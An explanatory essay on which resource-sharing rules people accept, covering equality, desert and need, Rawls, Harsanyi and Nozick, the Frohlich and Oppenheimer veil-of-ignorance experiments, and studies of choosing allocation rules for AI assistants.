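# What rules for sharing out resources people would accept from an AI

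## Equality, desert, need and what acceptance means

Distributive justice is the branch of moral and political philosophy about how people should share benefits and burdens, such as income, medical care, housing and taxes. Most writing on it is about governments. Researchers are now also testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems for such decisions, including medical triage. Any system that hands out something scarce has to apply some rule about who gets how much.

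No rule for sharing out resources is neutral, including keeping things as they are. Equal shares give hard workers no more than idle ones, while shares based on output leave little for people too ill to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* argues that a government which changes nothing "because people disagree" has in effect judged the present distribution better than every available alternative.

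An AI without a stated rule has the same problem. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) assign work to 12 recipients, which were smaller models. Most of the 20 favoured total output and distributed the work very unevenly. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 medical dilemmas and found that they tended to favour equal use of resources over the claims of the sickest. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues' label "equality" covered doubts about very expensive therapies that use up a shared budget, and someone who wanted the most health per dollar could have the same doubts. Still, in both experiments the models' choices followed a pattern that the people affected by such choices might well dispute.

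### Three children and a flute

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2009) described three children who want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no toys, and the third made the flute herself. Nobody disputes these facts. In *The Ideal and the Real*, a review of Sen's book in The New Republic, the philosopher Moshe Halbertal calls the children Anne, Bob and Clara and matches each with a school of thought. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total benefit, would give the flute to Anne, who can play it. Egalitarians would give it to Bob, who has no toys, and libertarians, who put ownership rights first, would give it to Clara, who made it.

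The story illustrates five ideas that people tend to confuse when they talk about fairness. Equality means that everyone gets the same share, whatever they did or lacked. A flute can't be divided, so here equality might mean taking turns. Need means that shares go first to those who lack something essential. Bob's claim comes closest to this, although a toy is a weak example of an essential.

Desert means that people's shares depend on what they did to earn them. Philosophers disagree about what earns a share, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the value of a person's contribution, the effort behind it and the burdens the person bore. Clara can appeal to any of these. She can also appeal to entitlement, a claim that rests on rules about property or office. Desert and entitlement often coincide, but someone who catches a criminal by accident is entitled to the reward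 without deserving it.

Efficiency can mean the largest total benefit, which favours Anne. Economists also use it to mean Pareto efficiency, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. That test doesn't help decide who should get the flute, because taking it from any child who has it would make that child worse off.

Sen thinks that a fair judge has to weigh all these claims, that no principle has automatic priority, and that the final decision may stay partly arbitrary. Halbertal, who is more critical of the theories, replaces the flute with a rare medicine that Clara has invented and will sell to a dying Anne only at an outrageous price. Clara's ownership then looks like a poor reason to let Anne die. If Halbertal is right, the weight a principle deserves depends on what is being shared, so a rule that suits bonuses may be wrong for medicine.

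### Rules that a computer can follow

A rule for software must be more exact than "weigh all the claims". For example, an institution might have to choose between four policies, each of which would give four people the following yearly incomes, in thousands.

| Policy | Incomes, lowest to highest | Average | Gini coefficient | Rank-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 20, 40, 96 | 40 | 0.46 | 21.5 |
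| B | 12, 22, 36, 70 | 35 | 0.34 | 23.25 |
| C | 15, 20, 25, 40 | 25 | 0.20 | 20 |
| D | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The incomes of n people, ordered from lowest to highest, are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Five rules lead to four different policies.

| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisation | highest (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | A |
| Floor constraint | highest average among policies with x₁ ≥ f (here f = 10) | B |
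| Weighted priority to the worst-off | highest w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ | B, with the weights below |
| Maximin | highest x₁ | C |
| Strict equality | x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ | D |

A floor above 4 and up to 12 leads to B, one above 12 and up to 15 leads to C, and a higher one rules out every policy. Policies C and D illustrate the most common objection to strict equality, because all four people, including the poorest, have more money under C than under D.

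Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, a philosopher, works out a weighted rule that lies between maximisation and maximin. It treats a distribution as a series of steps. Everyone gets at least x₁, so that amount counts in full. Three quarters of the people also get the step from x₁ to x₂. A maximiser would multiply that step by 3/4; in one of Buchak's examples the fraction is squared, which gives 9/16. The step from x₂ to x₃ counts 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the last step 1/16 instead of 1/4. For four people this adds up to

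(7x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄) / 16

so an extra thousand for the poorest person counts seven times as much as an extra thousand for the richest. Policy B comes first with 23.25. Without the squaring, the formula is plain maximisation and A wins. With the fourth power in place of the square, C wins, and ever higher powers approach maximin. Somebody has to choose the power, and the arithmetic offers no guidance on that.

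The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of incomes, counting each pair twice, divided by 2n² times the average income, where n is the number of people. Under policy A the six pairs differ by 296 in total, so the coefficient is 592 / 1,280, or about 0.46. In small groups the coefficient cannot reach 1, and with four people its maximum is 0.75. Experiments with two people therefore use the gap between the shares divided by their sum, which ranges from 0 to 1.

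With squared weights, Buchak's rule equals the average multiplied by (1 − Gini), and rules of her kind are also called "Gini social welfare functions". Shi and colleagues scored their AI models with a similar formula, output per unit of cost multiplied by (1 − Gini). The models' Gini coefficients ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, compared with 0.18 for random assignment and 0.75 for sending the work to the strongest performers, so the models were some way short of pure maximisers.

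The income table leaves out information that rules based on desert, need and entitlement require. A desert rule requires a record of contributions. If person i contributed cᵢ, that person's share of a sum S is S × cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₙ). A need rule requires a threshold zᵢ for each person and pays the largest shortfall, zᵢ − xᵢ, first. The thresholds can differ. All four people under policy D have an income of 14, but if one of them has to spend 6 on medicine, she has only 8 left for her other needs. Entitlement has no such formula because it depends on how each person got the money.

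### Rawls, Harsanyi and Nozick

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that just principles are those that rational people would agree on behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society they would occupy. He argued that they would prepare for the worst position and so reason by maximin. This leads to his difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The principle favours C over D because Rawls cared much more about how much the worst-off have than about how far they trail the rest. It may not override equal basic liberties, which come first in his theory, or fair equality of opportunity, which comes second. Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to single handouts goes beyond what he proposed.

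In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi started from much the same thought experiment as Rawls, which he had published first, and arrived at maximisation. Suppose you have the same chance, 1/n, of becoming each person in a society. Your expected utility (roughly, how well you can expect to do by your own standards) is then (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n, the society's average utility, and a rational person picks the society where it is highest. Utility need not rise in proportion to income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, policy B has the highest average utility, not policy A.

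In Harsanyi's best-known case against maximin, two patients have pneumonia and there is only one dose of an antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months from the drug. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets the dose, which Harsanyi thought plainly wrong. The example is a stronger objection to maximin as a rule for single treatments than to Rawls's principle for institutions, but an automated triage system would be allocating single treatments.

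The deeper disagreement is about probability. Rawls objected that people behind the veil have no evidence that they are equally likely to end up in each position. Harsanyi answered that anyone who follows maximin acts as though the worst position were certain or nearly certain, and has even less evidence for that. Buchak argues that even if the chances are equal, a rational person may care more about the worse outcomes than the better ones, which gives a reason to stop short of Harsanyi's conclusion. On that view, the veil alone does not lead to maximizing average utility, and the answer depends on which attitudes to risk are reasonable.

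Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), rejected the search for the right pattern of distribution. In his theory, people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received by a just transfer from someone entitled to it, and a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. Nozick would have said that nobody can judge policies A to D without knowing where the money came from. Critics object to his account of first ownership, which lets a person claim a previously free beach and charge a dollar for entry, provided that services such as lifeguards leave visitors no worse off than before. The account gives no weight to the possibility that someone else might have run the same beach for fifty cents.

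### Accepting a rule, a result or a decider

People can accept the rule behind a distribution, the result it gives them, or the person or system that decides, and they can accept any one of these without the others. A woman who gets 12 under policy B may agree that guaranteeing everyone a minimum is the right rule and still object to her share. Her neighbour who gets 70 may be happy with the money but think the rule is arbitrary. Both might object to a computer program making the decision but accept the same decision from an elected council.

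Whether people accept a result depends on how researchers ask them. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 150 people who judged their shares of an imaginary pirate treasure. In some versions, participants said whether their share was acceptable. In others, they could keep it or swap with another pirate, and keeping it counted as judging it fair. A person can find a share acceptable and still want to trade it for a better one, so calling a share acceptable and refusing to swap it are different kinds of acceptance.

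People accept a rule when they choose it, comply with it, say they are satisfied with it or refrain from protesting. Legitimacy is the right to apply a rule to people who disagree with it. A claimant who takes a reduced payment because she cannot afford to appeal has complied, but her compliance gives the agency no new right to apply the rule. Conversely, a court may have the right to impose a division that the losing side will never accept.

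Perceived legitimacy, people's belief that the decider has the standing to decide, lies between the two. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, Fehr and Wu (2026) define the related idea of procedural legitimacy as how far people regard a decision as acceptable because they think the procedure was fair, even when the decision went against them. Researchers can measure such beliefs, but judging whether they are correct requires argument, even when a large majority holds them.

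### Four ways to find out what people accept

In attitude surveys, people say directly which rule or policy they prefer. Surveys can reach a whole population and cover choices that researchers can't stage in a laboratory, such as who should get a vaccine first. But respondents' answers have no consequences for them, and most respondents know roughly where they stand in society. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought surveys of existing beliefs inadequate because people know their own interests, and those interests influence their idea of what is fair.

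Spectator experiments remove self-interest by having a person divide real money between two other people and gain nothing either way. Researchers classify spectators by how they respond to unequal pay, and *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) defines the types exactly. If one worker has w_H and the other has the smaller amount w_L, moving half the gap, (w_H − w_L) / 2, from the first to the second makes them equal. An egalitarian always moves that amount, and a libertarian moves nothing. A meritocrat moves more when luck accounts for more of the gap, up to the full half when luck alone produced it.

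Such choices isolate a person's judgement of what is fair, but they don't show whether the person would stick to that judgement if it left them worse off. They also involve few people. When two people divide a fixed sum, equality and maximin both lead to an even split, so the choice doesn't show which rule they followed. Fehr and Wu add that real redistribution concerns whole populations, where people seem to attend mostly to the very poor, the very rich and those near themselves.

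When participants' own money is at stake, researchers can see how much fairness is worth to them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Many people reject unfair offers, even from strangers they will never meet again. A weakness of these experiments is that different motives can lead to the same choice. Someone who keeps 80 of 100 may believe in equality but care little about it, or may believe that she earned the 80. Fehr and Wu note that researchers cannot tell such cases apart with most existing designs.

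Experiments behind a veil of ignorance have participants choose a rule before they learn which position they will get. Self-interest then gives each of them a reason to consider every position, which is why Frohlich and Oppenheimer used the method with student groups, most of which chose an income floor. They also argued that group discussion brings in experiences that no philosopher reasoning alone could supply. But participants in a laboratory still know their own talents and upbringing, and a vote for the option that is better for the poor may express concern for them or only a fear of being poor. People who agree behind the veil may also not agree afterwards. Frohlich and Oppenheimer themselves worried that people might resent a rule that had looked fair in advance once they had earned their money and seen the tax on it.

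## Student groups choosing an income rule behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but neither ran an experiment. Frohlich and Oppenheimer did, using small groups of students and real money. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987), an early report on this work, tested two predictions drawn from Rawls: that people behind the veil would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle. By 1992 there were results from 98 sessions at the universities of Manitoba, Maryland and Warsaw and at Florida State University. Nearly every group agreed on a rule, but only one group chose the rule representing the difference principle.

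### Five students and four rules

Five students sat at separate desks and read a handbook that described maximisation, maximin, a floor constraint and a range constraint. A range constraint means choosing the distribution with the highest average income among those that keep the gap between richest and poorest within a set limit. Anyone who wanted a floor or a range constraint had to name a dollar figure. The students ranked the rules and had to pass a short test on them before they could continue.

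They then practised alone on four sets of made-up household incomes. This was the first set.

| Distribution | Low | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $23,500 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $27,000 | $28,000 | $29,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 |
| 4 | $13,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $22,000 | $25,000 | $19,000 |

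The averages are weighted by the number of people in each class, so they can differ from the plain average of the five incomes in the same row. Maximisation leads to distribution 3, maximin to distribution 4, a floor of $10,000 to distribution 2, and a floor of $12,000 to distribution 1. After choosing a rule, each student drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned the student to an income class, and the student received $1 for every $10,000 of income. A student who had chosen maximisation and drew the lowest class got 60 cents, and the slip showed that maximin would have paid $1.30.

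Next, the five had to choose one rule together, for higher stakes. They knew that chance would decide their income classes, but they did not see the distributions in advance. The discussion lasted at least five minutes and about 25 on average, and ended only when all five voted in secret to end it. They then voted on the rules two at a time, again in secret, and a rule won only if all five preferred it to every other. The experimenters picked a distribution that fitted the winning rule and assigned each student to a class at random. If a group could not agree, the experimenters picked the distribution at random too, so the only reward for agreeing was some control over the pattern of incomes.

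Students could also propose their own rules, but a rule could not name a person and had to work for any set of distributions. This excluded strict equality, because an equal distribution might not be available, but students could approximate it with a rule that chose the distribution with the smallest range of incomes.

### A floor without a ceiling

The experimenters imposed a rule in ten of the 98 sessions and asked the group to choose one in the other 88. Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 (78%) chose a floor constraint, ten chose maximisation, seven chose a range constraint and one chose maximin. Three of the 63 added a range constraint to their floor.

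All seven groups that failed to agree were in Warsaw. Because of an oversight, students there had to stop talking and vote after five minutes, and the session ended if that vote failed. In North America, any student could ask for more discussion after a failed vote, and all 64 groups that needed a unanimous decision reached one. The time limit is the most likely explanation, but because it applied to every Polish group and no others, Polish students may also have disagreed more. The 12 Polish groups that did agree made similar choices to the other groups. Nine chose a floor constraint, two chose a range constraint and one chose maximisation.

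The students gave both moral and self-interested reasons for a floor. They argued that everyone should have food and shelter, that very poor people cannot get the education they need to escape poverty, and that a society without a floor would have more crime, which harms everybody. Those who wanted a low floor worried that people would stop working, or thought that workers were entitled to their earnings. One wanted to support only people who were physically or mentally unable to take care of themselves. Many disliked the range constraint because it limited how much anyone could make, including themselves, so a floor with no upper limit gave most students something they wanted.

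A single forceful speaker could change the result. In one group, a student insisted on judging "as if I'm some kind of god", looking down on society, and argued for the highest average income. The group went along, though one participant said, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom."

Most of the support for the floor constraint was there before any discussion began. When the students first ranked the rules, after reading only a short description of each, 57% put the floor constraint first and 10% put maximin first. The floor constraint's share was about the same just before the discussion and rose to 70% after the group's decision. Where the experimenters imposed a rule, 25 of 50 students ranked the floor constraint first both before and after. Discussing and deciding therefore seem to have won some students over.

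Many of the unanimous votes also involved compromise. Of the 76 groups that were required to reach a unanimous decision and did, only 20 had every member rank the group's choice first. In the other 56, at least one student voted for a rule while preferring another. This is a kind of acceptance, and people in politics often have to settle for it, but it is weaker than a shared belief about what is fair.

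Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the set-up to see whether the result depended on it. In some sessions, each student received a credit of $40, and the group's rule determined how much of it each would lose. The researchers expected the prospect of losses to make students focus on the worst outcome, and so make groups more likely to choose maximin. Of these 22 groups, 15 still chose a floor constraint, six chose maximisation and none chose maximin. In the matching sessions about gains, two of the 35 groups that reached a decision chose maximisation. Maximisation may have been more common in the loss sessions because people often take more risks when they are trying to avoid a loss.

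The wording of the handbook could also have influenced the students. Its usual opening stated that a person's lifetime income is partly the result of genetic and social accidents, an idea that favours redistribution. Six groups received a version without that passage or any reference to justice. Four of them chose a floor constraint and two chose maximisation. Six groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the wording.

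### Earning the money and paying the tax

Students who draw an income from a bag have no reason to feel that they earned it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore ran 28 sessions, all in Maryland, in which the students worked, to find out whether earners would resent the tax. In 18 of them, the group first chose a rule, unanimously in 13 and by majority vote in five. In the other ten, the experimenters announced a floor of $9,900, the average floor that groups in the earlier sessions had chosen, and allowed no discussion. An AI that applies a rule its users didn't choose is in much the same position as the experimenters in those ten sessions.

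The students knew they would have to perform a task, but not what it was, so they could not predict whether they would be good at it. In each of three rounds, they corrected spelling mistakes in a dense passage by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, which contained about twenty mistakes. The first four corrections earned 25 cents each, the next four $1.50 each, and any further ones $3 each. After each round, the experimenters converted the earnings into a yearly salary, at $8,320 per dollar, and redistributed them according to the rule.

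Under a floor constraint, everyone above the floor paid the same percentage of what they had earned beyond it. If person i earned eᵢ and the floor was f, the tax rate was

t = (total of f − eᵢ for everyone below the floor) / (total of eᵢ − f for everyone above it)

For example, suppose five students correct 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 mistakes and earn $0.50, $1, $4, $7 and $13. A floor of $9,900 a year is equivalent to $1.19 a round. The two lowest earners fall short of the floor by a total of 88 cents, and the other three earn a total of $20.43 above it. A tax of about 4% on that $20.43 covers the shortfall, and the top earner pays 51 cents. With a floor of $23,400, the highest that any group in these sessions chose, the rate would be about 27%.

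The lowest earners faced different incentives, because under the $9,900 floor anyone who made four or fewer corrections took home the same $1.19. A student who could not make five therefore had no financial reason to make any.

The students' support for the rule barely changed. Before the work began, 68 of 105 ranked the floor constraint first, and 66 did so at the end. Average satisfaction with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.80 before the first round and 3.85 after the last. At the end it was 4.00 among students who had paid more in tax than they received and 3.71 among those who had received more than they paid. But the net taxpayers' satisfaction is weak evidence of how people would react to a heavy tax, because the tax in the example was light.

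### Chosen rules and imposed rules

Students produced more when their group had chosen the rule, and nearly all of the difference came from those who received transfers. The table gives the average number of corrections per student. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large in the last round if the two kinds of session did not really differ. Researchers usually look for a value below .05.

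| Students | Chosen rule, first round | Chosen rule, last round | Imposed rule, first round | Imposed rule, last round | p (last round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.82 | 7.02 | 5.70 | 6.02 | .074 |
| Received transfers | 3.66 | 5.42 | 3.20 | 3.05 | .002 |
| Paid tax | 7.51 | 8.32 | 7.52 | 8.17 | .641 |

The overall gap of one correction is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The gap among recipients is much larger, but it compares only 38 students with 21, and the 21 came from at most ten groups. The analysis treats students as independent, but people working in the same room affect each other, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the p-value implies. Whether a student counted as a recipient also depended partly on their own output, so choosing a rule could have distorted the comparison by changing who became a recipient. However, the proportion of recipients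 was similar in both kinds of session, at 45% and 42%.

Students who had taken part in choosing the rule were also more confident in their ranking of the rules. After the last round, their confidence averaged 4.13 out of 5, against 3.67 for the other students (p = .006). Among those who had taken part, confidence rose during the work from 3.84 to 4.26 in groups that had decided unanimously, but stayed at 4.04 in groups that had decided by majority vote.

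The results on satisfaction are less secure. Before the first round, average satisfaction was 3.94 with a chosen rule and 3.33 with an imposed one, but only 15 people with an imposed rule answered. After the last round, 42 of them answered. Their average was 3.60, against 3.90 for people with a chosen rule, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that experience with the imposed rule had made students like it more. But nearly three times as many people answered the second time, so the average may have risen because it included different people.

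In all of these comparisons, the groups that chose their rule had also discussed it, while the groups with an imposed rule had no discussion. The students who chose may therefore have worked harder because they had got to know each other. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue against this explanation. If discussion had created team spirit, output should have been higher from the first round, but first-round output was almost the same in both kinds of session. Team spirit should also have affected taxpayers as well as recipients. Finally, students who preferred the rule in force made more corrections in the last round than those who preferred a different one (6.92 against 5.03), although the two groups of students had started about equal. This suggests that the content of the rule mattered, and not only the discussion.

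These arguments make team spirit alone a less likely explanation but do not rule it out. Recipients learned only after the first round that others were paying for them, and they may have felt a stronger duty to people they had just spent half an hour talking to. Taxpayers were already producing a lot and had less room to improve, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out. People who agreed with the rule may also have differed from the rest in other ways, since the experimenters did not decide who agreed. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede that they cannot tell whether the choice or the discussion raised the recipients' output, because they had no groups that discussed the rules and then had one imposed on them.

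An incident from a pilot session suggests that personal contact had some effect. A very productive student discovered after the first round that another member of the group had not corrected a single mistake. When the second round started, he put down his pencil and watched the other man. After about a minute he saw that the man was trying hard but was bad at spelling, and he went back to work at full speed. Taxpayers in a large country, or users of an automated system, rarely see how hard a recipient is trying.

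### Students, small sums and a short menu

The most obvious objection is that the participants were students, many of them from comfortable families, who probably did not expect to be poor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that political views, expected salaries and other personal characteristics did not predict which rule a group chose. But they compared only students, so this result is weak evidence of how pensioners or people on welfare would choose. Researchers in other countries, including South Korea and Australia, later ran versions of the experiment and generally found little support for maximin either. In the United States, the political scientists Karpowitz and Mendelberg ran one with 470 people aged 18 to 78 for *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?* Only 11% ranked maximin first before the discussion, close to the 10% in the original sessions. The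 average age was only 28, so older people remain poorly represented.

In a related experiment, participants voted on distributive rules in a small model democracy with little social mobility. *Choosing Inequality* (Wolf and Lenger, 2013) reports that they too generally accepted stark inequality as long as a strong income floor was in place.

The small sums are a more serious problem for using the results against Rawls. He was writing about people's lifelong prospects, while the students stood to win or lose a few dollars, or $40 at most. Someone willing to gamble with $40 might be far more cautious about risking lifelong poverty. Wider gaps between the best and worst incomes in the practice rounds made no significant difference to the floors that groups chose, but even those gaps involved only a few dollars. Rawls later moved some way towards the students' view. In the introduction to the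 paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, he accepted that a theory which raises general well-being above a guaranteed minimum is also a reasonable form of liberal justice, though he still considered his own the most reasonable.

The students may also have wanted a floor mainly as insurance for themselves. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no link between support for a floor and students' attitudes to risk, which they measured by asking what students would pay for a lottery ticket and what price they would accept for one. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), who studied individuals, found that observers with nothing at stake proposed more equal shares than people behind the veil, apparently because attitudes to risk affected what people behind the veil chose.

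All four rules on the menu depend only on the pattern of incomes, and none takes account of what people did or what they lack. In most sessions nobody had done anything to earn the money, so desert could play no part. The sessions with spelling tasks came closer to testing it, because maximisation there meant no tax and everyone kept what they had earned. Of the 18 groups, fifteen chose a floor constraint, three chose a range constraint and none chose maximisation.

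One of the groups with a range constraint set the allowed range at zero, which gave everyone the same pay. Its members reasoned that all five had arrived equally unprepared and could trust each other to make an effort. They said they would never choose the same rule for fifty million people.

A floor constraint also had the advantage of being the compromise on the list. Maximisation considers only the average income and maximin only the lowest, while a floor constraint gives some weight to both. In the practice rounds, the distribution with the highest average always had the lowest floor. Real policies do not always involve this conflict, so the examples may have made maximisation look harsher than it has to be.

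### How high the floor should be

Agreement on a floor did not extend to its height. These are the floors that groups chose at each site.

| Site | Groups | Average floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

The North American averages are close to each other and slightly above the poverty line of the time, about $10,000 a year. But the floors chosen by individual groups ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. In the Maryland sessions with spelling tasks alone, 13 groups of students at the same university, who had all read about the same rules, chose floors between $3,600 and $23,400.

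Frohlich and Oppenheimer measured how strongly the members of each group favoured redistribution in general. This accounted for 44% of the variation in the floors, or 57% when combined with location. Students' existing opinions therefore helped a lot to predict how high a group's floor would be, but did little to predict whether the group would choose one.

The voting procedure may also matter. In the run by Karpowitz and Mendelberg, the average floor across 94 groups was $27,074, in the dollars of a later period, and floors ranged from nothing to $50,000. Under majority rule, mixed groups with more women than men set floors about $3,600 higher than those with more men, a difference that barely passed a lenient statistical test. When groups had to decide unanimously, gender balance made almost no difference, but majority-liberal groups set floors about $8,300 higher than the rest.

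The height of the floor matters so much because it can turn a floor constraint into a different rule. In the practice example above, a floor of $6,000 or less gives the same distribution as maximisation, and a floor of more than $12,000 gives the same distribution as maximin. Under the instructions for the group stage, a group that asked for a floor higher than any available distribution could provide received the distribution with the highest floor, as it would have under maximin. Some of the Polish groups, with floors of up to $24,000, may therefore have ended up with the maximin result without voting for it. One student objected during a discussion that a very high floor was almost the same as maximising the minimum.

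Rawls rejected mixed principles partly because he could not see how people behind the veil would agree on the level of the minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that their groups did agree on one, by talking and bargaining. They also think a fair floor has to depend on circumstances, since a medieval village could never have afforded $10,000 a year for each household. That is a good reason for rich and poor societies to have different floors, but it does not explain why students at one American university, thinking about the same economy, chose floors that differed by a factor of more than six.

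## Choosing a rule for an AI assistant behind the veil

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students chose rules for the incomes of an imaginary society. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford asked people to choose a rule for an AI assistant instead. They wanted an alternative to two common ways of picking values for AI. One is to survey people's moral intuitions, which conflict and may be self-serving. The other is to start from a moral theory, which avoids the conflict but imposes the theory on people who reject it. Behind a veil, ordinary people would choose the rule, and none of them could choose one to favour themselves.

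### Four fields and one helper

Each participant joined a group of four players, who each harvested trees in a separate field. Some fields had many more trees than others, and players were assigned to them at random. An AI assistant could add to the players' harvests, and the participant chose the rule it followed. The maximising rule was "Collect as many trees as possible". The other rule gave priority to the worst-off by sending the assistant to the players who started with the poorest fields. The assistant collected more in a dense field than in a sparse one, so under maximisation it helped the players who were already ahead.

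Participants expected a bonus of up to £1.50 that grew with the harvest in their own field. Controls learned which field they had before choosing a rule. The others chose behind the veil, with a one in four chance of having each field, so those who cared only about their own average bonus should have chosen maximisation.

The researchers recruited 2,508 UK residents for five versions of the experiment and analysed the responses of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. The odds ratios below compare the odds of choosing the worst-off rule behind the veil with the odds in the control group.

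| Study | Recruits | What was different | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with text and charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | .003 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | .002 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game live | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | .036 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | .049 |
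| 5 | 235 | The rules had neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect | .21 |

The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not. If half of the controls chose the worst-off rule, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of people behind the veil did, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean about 90%. The two large studies gave the most precise and the lowest estimates, so the true odds ratio is probably closer to 2 or 3 than to 9.

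In study 5, 196 participants saw bar charts of the harvests but no description of the rules, and the study detected no effect of the veil. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people may need the rules described in words before the veil prompts them to think morally. That is plausible, since studies 1 and 4 were about as small and did find an effect. But the null result does not rule out an effect in study 5.

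If wording does matter this much, whoever writes the description has some power over the result. Software may also need a different description than people do. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that the best way to make a language model follow a particular criterion was to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness", which led models to mix in prior ideas of fairness. A developer might therefore have to present a rule to the public in words and to the model as a formula, then show that the two match.

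### Asking again from a new field

After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant to a random field and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people who now had a selfish reason to switch rules. For example, someone with a sparse field might have chosen the worst-off rule, received the assistant's help and then been assigned a dense field, where the same rule would bring no help.

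In study 2, 66% of the people in that position who had first chosen behind the veil kept the worst-off rule, compared with 30% of controls. The veil did not make maximisation more stable. When people who had chosen maximisation moved from a dense field to a sparse one, 29% of the veil group and 33% of controls kept it. Weidinger and colleagues connect these results with Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people still endorse their principles after thinking them through.

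The gap between 66% and 30% probably overstates the veil's effect. The analysis covered only people whose first rule had helped them. Controls in sparse fields knew their position when they chose the worst-off rule, so many of them may have chosen it because it helped them. Controls who chose it in a dense field, against their own interest, were probably the most committed to it, and the analysis left them out. People behind the veil could not match the rule to their field, so the veil group would have contained a larger share of committed people even if the veil had changed nobody's mind. The extra round was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping their rule. In studies 4 and 5, the veil had no significant effect on whether people kept their rule.

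The other three players were bots in every study, though only participants in study 4 knew this. The experiments therefore measured whether people stand by a rule they chose themselves. A user of a real AI system would more often face a rule that someone else chose, and a player with a dense field might resent a stranger's decision to send all the help elsewhere.

### Fairness or insurance

Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice in their own words, to find out whether people behind the veil were being fair or protecting themselves. Two raters who did not know each participant's group marked whether each answer mentioned fairness, equality or something similar. In study 1, these mentions accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a standard measure of statistical fit, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and no more than 2.5% for political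 orientation. People behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often than controls did.

The researchers conclude that fairness matters more than risk, but their comparison is uneven because the fairness measure came from the reasons people gave after making this particular choice, while the risk measure came from a general questionnaire. One participant wrote that, without knowing which field they would get, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That could express a principle or a wish to protect themselves against a bad outcome. In study 4, the veil still made participants more likely to choose the worst-off rule, even though they knew that no other human would gain or lose. Some of them were presumably protecting themselves, or used "fair" to describe any result that looked even.

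A more direct test compares choices behind the veil with ordinary gambles. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews several such experiments. In one by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, 167 students in Mannheim could move some of 12 points from a better position to a worse one, but half of whatever they moved disappeared. They moved 1.6 points on average when they knew they held the better position. In a pure gamble, where both positions were possible outcomes for the same student, they moved 3.1. Behind the veil, where another student would get whichever position they did not, they moved 3.5. Caution alone could therefore explain most of what students moved behind the veil. A similar experiment with 192 students in Alicante found no significant difference between the gamble and the veil.

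Averages can hide differences between people. At Xiamen University in China, 92 students each made 40 choices behind the veil and 40 in gambles. For 51 of them, the researchers could not tell the two sets of choices apart. Another 24 gave more to the poorer position when it might belong to someone else, and 17 gave less. These 17 took risks with another person's income that they would not take with their own, which is hard to describe as fairness to the worst-off.

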